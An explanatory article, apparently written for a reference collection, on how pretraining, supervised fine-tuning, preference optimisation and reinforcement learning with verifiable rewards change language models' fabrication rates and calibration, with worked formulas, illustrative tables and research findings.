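# Training stages and hallucination: how supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and instruction tuning change fabrication rates

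## What are the training stages, and how is fabrication counted?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first and longest stage teaches the network to predict text and produces a base model. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Both before and after post-training, a model can produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Post-training changes how often the model hallucinates, how often it declines to answer, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. These effects are easy to confuse when they are measured with a single score.

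### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks for the birth date of Ingrid Solheim, an invented botanist. The answer is 14 March 1931, and it appears on the web in a single obituary.

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few whose training pipeline is open enough to follow such a question from start to finish. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and the saved copies of the model (checkpoints) for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled web text, academic PDFs and similar material. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion more to accustom them to long inputs.

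The objective throughout is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],\qquad \hat p(x)=\prod_i \hat p(w_i\mid w_1\ldots w_{i-1})$$

$x$ is a text drawn from the training distribution $p$, $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. In the second equation, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_i$, each given the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

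The formula does not measure whether a statement is true. When the obituary comes up in training, the loss falls if the model puts more probability on "14 March 1931" after the botanist's name. If the newspaper had misprinted the year, training would have raised the probability of the misprint in the same way. Training favours true statements only in so far as they outnumber false ones in the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out the problem with this in *Direct Preference Optimization*: a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

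Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. SFT on instructions with suitable replies is usually called instruction tuning. The loss is the same cross-entropy, but the prompt no longer counts towards it, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He gives figures of about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and around a million, mostly written by other models, for open recipes two years later. If the set includes the Solheim question with the right date, training makes each token of that date more likely, whether or not the base model had retained it from the obituary. If the example response is "I don't know", training makes those words more likely instead. Whoever wrote the response may have checked it, but the loss measures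 only how closely the model matches it.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, with a human rater or another model picking the better response in each pair. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model on these choices. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model then generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

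Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. Their direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over all the comparisons in the data, each with a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the loss for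 a pair is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the winner and halving that of the loser reduces the loss to 0.626. The loss falls whenever $\rho(y_w)$ rises relative to $\rho(y_l)$, even if both responses become less likely.

This objective favours true responses only if the judge does. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Suppose one response gives a confident wrong date for Solheim with a sentence about her childhood, and the other admits ignorance. A rater who has never seen the obituary will choose on grounds other than accuracy. Mathematics is an exception, because developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

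The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced it under that name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which in its basic form returns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same questions. Lambert notes that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time, because a question it always or never gets right offers no contrast to learn from.

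This is the first stage whose objective includes correctness, though only as agreement between a final answer and a checker. For the Solheim question, 14 March 1931 would score 1, while any other date or "I don't know" would score 0. Most public benchmarks create the same incentive to guess. Few factual questions like this one reach this stage, because the problems come mainly from mathematics, code and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

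*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes SFT, DPO and RLVR as consecutive phases. Olmo 3 follows that order, but many larger systems do not. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through large-scale reinforcement learning, then a round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that several developers changed their approach in 2026 and now train separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4), which they distil into one. Pipelines like these make it much harder to attribute a change in behaviour to a single stage.

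### What counts as a hallucination

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three commercial chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek's model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. These answers are fabrications, because the model lacks a specific detail and supplies one anyway.

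Repeating a common falsehood is a different failure from fabrication, and the literature calls it an imitative falsehood. People often write the false statement, so it appears many times in the training data and the model learns to reproduce it. More training data does not necessarily fix this, because imitative falsehoods come from data that are plentiful and wrong, whereas fabrication happens where the data are thin.

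A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) separates these failures of faithfulness from failures of factuality, which are judged against real-world facts. One of its tests, NQ-Swap, takes a passage containing the answer to a question and replaces that answer with a random name or item of the same type. The model must answer with the replacement, and giving the true answer instead counts as a hallucination.

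Some broader definitions of hallucination also count output that is not false. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a common division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not support but which may be true. The survey also includes failures to follow instructions, such as writing a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. The faithfulness score of Hong and colleagues likewise includes two instruction-following tests. Under such a definition, a tuned model can improve its hallucination score by following instructions better, even if it states just as many falsehoods.

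### Three readings of confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can mean the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. If the model gives Solheim's date of birth as "14 March 1931", this is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. The result depends on wording, because "March 14, 1931" is the same answer but a different string, and the two strings split the probability between them. Multiple-choice tests avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D.

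Repeated sampling is another way around the problem. Researchers can ask a model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the measure of confidence. If six of the ten answers give 14 March, however they phrase it, confidence is 60%. Even two samples can be quite informative. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each of 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and counted disagreement as a refusal to answer. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but their penalised scores imply that wrong answers fell more, from about 28% to 9%.

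Finally, the model can state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "I believe". SFT and preference optimisation train these words directly, like any other output, but neither loss ties the stated confidence to the token probabilities. A model may give its most common answer for a date only three times in ten and still write that it is certain. A finding about one kind of confidence therefore need not hold for another.

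Whichever reading one uses, calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. The classic comparison is with a weather forecaster: of all the days on which she gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, $B_1$ to $B_M$, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

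where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in a group, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence. Say a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and 400 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

A model can have a low ECE and still produce many falsehoods. A model that reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is always wrong but perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 0% confidence to every answer.

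### Counting right, wrong and declined

Measuring fabrication requires counting how often a model answers correctly, answers wrongly, or declines to answer (abstains). Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share answered wrongly. The wrong-when-not-right rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Some benchmarks publish this figure as the "hallucination rate". The following numbers, invented for illustration, show results for a base model and two tuned versions of it on the same 1,000 questions.

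| | Base model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 450 | 520 |
| Wrong | 500 | 150 | 470 |
| Declined | 0 | 400 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 52% |
| Error rate | 50% | 15% | 47% |
| Wrong-when-not-right rate | 100% | 27% | 98% |

B has the highest accuracy and A the lowest, but A does best by a wide margin on both other measures. Compared with the base model, A gives 350 fewer wrong answers, 50 fewer right ones and 400 more refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, B scores 520 − 470$L$ and A scores 450 − 150$L$. B scores higher only when $L$ is below about 0.22, meaning that a wrong answer does less than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

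Any model that never declines has a wrong-when-not-right rate of 100%, unless it makes no mistakes at all. A model with 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones would therefore score the same as the base model in the table. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The error rate counts falsehoods, but a model can bring it to zero by refusing everything, so both rates need to be read alongside accuracy.

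Real models differ as sharply as A and B. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Of the questions they didn't get right, o4-mini answered 97% wrongly and GPT-5-mini 25%. These counts depend on the prompt. When the researchers added a note that declining would earn no credit, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and its error rate rose to 76.7%, practically the same as o4-mini's.

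### Why a base model needs examples in its prompt

The prompt matters even more when one of the models is a base model, because a base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if completing a list of quiz questions. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a stray definition of the year 2009, so a grader has to decide where the answer stops.

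The standard remedy is few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts several solved examples, often three to eight, before the question and the model continues the pattern. But if every example ends in a definite answer, nearly every continuation will too, so the base model's zero refusals in the table may be due as much to the prompt as to the training. Including an example that ends in "I don't know" could change the count.

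A tuned model doesn't need few-shot examples. It normally receives only the question, inside a chat template, which is a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. If testers compare it in that form with a few-shot base model, they mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Giving both models the same examples removes that difference but tests the tuned model in a format unlike its ordinary use. Testers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer choices, without generating any text. This method suits base models well, but it can't detect an invented date, and it can detect a refusal only if the tester includes one among the choices.

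Prompt format can affect scores more than the training being studied. Lambert reports that some changes of format take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, because an answer in the wrong form is counted as wrong. The base model may also have seen instruction data already. Ettinger and colleagues put such data, along with written-out reasoning, into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare it for post-training. Repeated runs of one evaluation also differ even when nothing in the set-up changes, with standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.5 points on most of the post-training tests used for Olmo 3. Given this variation and only 1,000 questions, B's two-point lead over its base model in accuracy could be chance, but A's 35-point drop in error rate is too large to be chance.

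## Why does a base model make things up, and does it know when it is guessing?

Errors in the training text explain only some of a base model's falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that even a model trained on error-free text will state falsehoods about some kinds of fact, as long as its probabilities roughly match those of the text. Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

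### From judging statements to writing them

The plausible statements of some kind, such as statements about birthdays, can be divided into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. Admissions of ignorance count as valid. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The base model $\hat p$ also gives every statement a probability. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal{E}$, which is the chance that a statement it generates is false.

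The judging task is a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked evenly at random. A classifier has to label each one valid or not. Any language model can serve as this classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of wrong labels is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

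$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\left|\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})\right|$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of statements above the threshold, so $\delta$ is a calibration gap, the difference between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of the real text does.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. The first is accepting a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Falsehoods make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each appears with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. The model therefore produces each accepted falsehood at least twice as often as the test does, so these falsehoods add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

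The classifier can also err by rejecting a true statement whose probability is at or below the threshold. True statements make up half of the test, so twice the rate of this error is the share of the training text that lies at or below the threshold. The share of the model's own output there is the same, give or take $\delta$. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid statements and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's total output. The rest of the output at or below the threshold is false. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

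Suppose the web crawl missed Ingrid Solheim's obituary, so the model has no information about her birthday. If we ignore the year and exclude answers such as "I don't know", there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about every wrong date but wrong whenever the true date comes up, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half. Because no date is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

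### Why facts that appear once matter

The harder the classification task, the higher the bound. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so a good model classifies spellings well and the theorem predicts few spelling mistakes. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so for facts like these the bound depends on how many of the facts the model will need were missing from its training data.

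A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from the training data using the facts that appear exactly once. If the data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, the chance that the next mention from the same source concerns somebody new is about 20%. The model may well have memorised those 200 dates, but a source that has produced many one-off facts probably has many more that aren't in the training data.

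In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, the step from missing facts to errors uses a neat trick. Training on data that never mention Solheim's birthday cannot depend on what the right date is, so one can imagine somebody drawing the date by lot after training has finished. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, its expected error on that question is then exactly one half, as in the example above. With $N$ training examples, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

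$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ (the singleton rate) is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$, and $K$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong, before corrections. With 100 million examples, the correction terms lower this bound by about 2 percentage points, to 18% before subtracting $\delta$. With a million examples they lower it by 12 points, and with 10,000 the bound disappears.

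The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate is hardly above the singleton rate.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a version of this result for a model that writes without a prompt. One example is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but almost every sentence of this kind that a model makes up will be false. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The 2026 paper adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". It also requires a weaker form of calibration, checked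 at a single threshold, and derives the appears-once bound as a special case of the classification theorem.

That wider theorem matters because some fabrications have other causes. Books and articles usually appear on many web pages, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are known for inventing references. The bound is only a minimum, and the likely cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and colleagues give a clearer example, the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", because both end in "out of". It has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" without using the opening pronoun, so across the two sentences it will be wrong at least half the time,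 however much text it was trained on.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the appears-once relation on models simple enough to train by the thousand. They trained bigram models, which choose each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is one half rather than one because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. This supports the direction of the relation, but a bigram model of film records is very different from a large language model trained on the web.

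### How much rests on the assumptions

The assumption of clean data is harmless, because errors copied from real text would only add to the falsehoods that the bound requires.

The assumption that errors greatly outnumber valid answers holds for dates, names and citations. It fails for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so the term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem that needs no calibration term. Their version with prompts also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The true error rate will be above the estimate if users ask about obscure people more often than web pages mention them, and could be below it if users mostly ask about celebrities.

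The argument depends mostly on $\delta$ being small, and the cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose we multiply the probability a trained model assigns to every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the total is still 1. At $s=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If 70% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 60% of real text does, shrinking those probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. So $\delta$ is zero for a model that has reached a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

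This applies to the loss on the whole distribution of text, though, and real training uses a finite sample. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models, with 44 million parameters by default, on invented biographies and tested them on invented people who had never appeared in training. Early on, the models had learned only how common each birthplace or employer was overall, and their predictions for unseen people matched those frequencies. When they began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about unseen people, so their calibration on those people got worse.

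A gap of this kind weakens the theorem's bound without making the model more accurate. If a model puts all its probability on one wrong date for Solheim, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls to zero, yet the model is wrong every time.

### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Some models never hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, describes one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Another repeats error-free training documents word for word. These models don't contradict the theorem, because they aren't calibrated to the text. If real documents about Solheim always give her birthday and the model always says "I don't know", $\delta$ is 1 and the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

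However, such a model predicts text very badly, because it gives almost no probability to the date that actually follows. Its cross-entropy loss is therefore enormous, and further pretraining would soon undo its cautious behaviour. The theorem thus applies to models that stay close to the pretraining objective. Post-training can move a model away from that objective, and Kalai and Vempala warned in 2023 against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

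A model that gives up calibration can still hallucinate, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that to avoid hallucinating in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model must stop producing statements that were not in its training data. They argue that any such statement is very unlikely to be true. Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true, a million statements never appeared in training, and nothing in the data makes one of those million more credible than another. Any particular unseen statement then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements is therefore almost always wrong, and a model that puts all its probability on one of them almost certainly picks a false one.

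This result doesn't apply to admitting ignorance, because the words "I don't know" can come straight from the training data. It doesn't apply to the calculator either, because Das and Srivastava assume that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. That isn't so for arithmetic, where a model can work out new truths from a rule. Their result is about arbitrary facts, where the only safe choices are to repeat what the data contained or to decline to answer.

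Miao and Kearns found that a milder departure from calibration can also reduce falsehoods. When they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples while fine-tuning language models on biographies, the models became overconfident about those examples and generated up to 40% fewer falsehoods, with no loss of accuracy. The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. The share of facts that appeared once had not changed, so the gain came from miscalibration, which is consistent with the theory.

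### Can a base model tell a guess from a fact?

To decline to answer at the right moments, a model needs some signal that separates what it has learned from what it is making up. The standard early evidence for such a signal comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters in two ways.

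In the first test, the researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). Without worked examples, these probabilities were near 50% and meant little. With 20 examples in the prompt, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. It helped further to show the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them, especially when answers were short. For example, if four attempts name Thomas Jefferson and one names James Monroe, the disagreement is a sign that Monroe may be wrong.

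The second test measured whether the model could predict, before answering, that it would get a question right. The researchers called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it, with a small extra output attached, to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. They measured success by the chance that a question the model usually got right received a higher P(IK) than one it usually got wrong. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

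| Questions tested (52-billion-parameter model) | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's estimate of whether it knows the answer is a strong signal on trivia. It carries over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Calibration suffered more than these results suggest, because after training on trivia alone, the model gave low estimates for nearly all the story questions. Some of what it learned still generalised. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it put its chance of knowing at 18%. The figure rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question,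 although they had never trained the model on questions with documents attached.

P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows, but it reflects how hard a question is for any model more. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model gave slightly higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, at 0.46 against 0.41 for one model and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other.

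Neither test shows a base model using this knowledge unprompted. P(True) needed worked examples to be reliable, and P(IK) needed extra training of the whole network. Both show that the information can be extracted, and extraction generally worked better in larger models. Zucchet and colleagues' results with small models are consistent with this. The models were overconfident in their predictions about strangers, but less confident than in their predictions about people they had learned about.

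### Why the doubt goes unspoken

A base model continues a text the way similar texts usually do. People who write "Ingrid Solheim was born on" nearly always know the date and go on to give it. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to break off and say it has no idea, because its training text contains few such retractions. The most likely continuation is therefore a date, even when the model has no good candidate for the correct one.

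The uncertainty then shows up in the spread of probability over dates, which a single answer doesn't show but repeated sampling reveals. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

A base model may not use a way to express doubt even when the prompt offers one. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" and found that their largest model chose it too rarely. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and 20 worked examples did not fix the problem. The model could judge quite well whether a single proposed answer was true or false, so the difficulty came at least partly from the question format.

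Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not by itself stop a base model from making things up. The calibrated learner in Kalai and colleagues' proof declines each question exactly as often as the source text does. Suppose 2% of the texts that raise an obscure person's birthday state that the date is unknown. The learner then declines 2% of the time and, if the date was missing from its training text, makes one up the other 98% of the time. How often it declines depends on what the writers knew, and they may have known a great deal that the model never learned.

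## How does each training stage change the match between confidence and accuracy?

The best-known illustration of how post-training affects calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compare confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they lie well away from it. The plots show the model only before and after post-training, so they don't show which stage made calibration worse.

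In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the same thing in an RLHF model built from their own base models, and they largely fixed its calibration on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/$T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At 2.5, a model that puts 95% on one option and 5% on another ends up with 76% and 24%. This single setting worked on all three tests. Temperature never changes which option is most likely, so RLHF seems mainly to have exaggerated differences in probability that already existed in the base model. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

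Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the stages separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions for three passes (epochs) and measured its ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia sentences and on exam questions, always using the probability of a single token as confidence. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and extra passes worsened it further, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Calibration suffered most with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. When the researchers cut Alpaca and a set of about 11,000 volunteer-written examples to the same size, the volunteer-written set worsened calibration less. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model caused no significant further decline in calibration.

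RLHF may have looked harmless to calibration because Zhu and colleagues ran that stage with LoRA, which limited what training could change. They used LoRA to save computing power, since it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In their own instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA preserved calibration, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 as training went on.

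### Why predicting text produces calibrated answers

Most answers are longer than one token, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured the model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model to judge this for trivia questions. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counted as right if that group's answer was correct.

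In more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones. This is surprising because pretraining never groups answers by meaning or rewards accurate confidence.

The explanation lies in the cross-entropy loss, and it extends the reason for expecting a small calibration gap $\delta$ in Kalai and colleagues' theorem: if a simple shift of probability would lower the loss, training should have made it already. There the shift applied to every statement above one threshold. Here it can differ at each level of confidence. Let $z$ be an answer to question $x$, let $c$ be the model's confidence on that question, and adjust the probabilities by an amount $\tau(c)$:

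$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the largest group}\\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A small adjustment $\tau(c)$ changes the average loss on questions with confidence $c$ by $\tau(c)\,(c-\mathrm{acc}(c))$, where $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is the model's accuracy on those questions. If the model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. Lowering confidence to 60% would cut the part of the loss that depends on it from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. If no adjustment of this kind reduces the loss, confidence must equal accuracy at every level, which is the definition of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent.

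They conjecture, but haven't proved, that training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn. Because a model writes token by token, it would have to start shifting probability at the first token, which requires some estimate of the answer it is about to give. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less plausible for a long calculation, where the model can't predict the result before working through the steps.

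Two results support the conjecture. First, the researchers trained small LoRA additions to five Qwen base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. The set-ups in which this was easy to learn were also the well-calibrated ones. Second, when base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, their calibration broke down and they became underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, but many of the other samples were wrong, so its share of the samples was well below 100%.

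### Why preference training offers no such guarantee

SFT also uses the cross-entropy loss, so the argument can apply to it, but only for questions like those in the fine-tuning data and only while training is still improving predictions on new examples.

Preference optimisation minimises something else. The ideal end point that RLHF and DPO share, as Rafailov and colleagues derive it, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

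Suppose the reference model puts 60% on one birthday and 40% on another, and is right 60% of the time in such cases. Raters choose the first date 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds in favour of that date are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model's confidence rises from 60% to 92% while its accuracy stays at 60%. Training usually stops well short of this end point, but the formula does not depend on how often the model is right.

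Rewarding right answers directly doesn't restore calibration either. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. A model that always gives the first answer gets an average reward of 0.6, while a model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the first answer, but its confidence, measured by repeated sampling, is then 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

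Nakkiran and colleagues say that their reason for expecting calibration no longer applies after preference training, but this does not prove that such training must produce overconfidence. Among the three versions of Mistral-7B they compared, the one trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. Many of the released instruct models they tested were also overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that plain DPO had the worst calibration of the four methods it compared, and that further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced the error.

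### Near-certain errors

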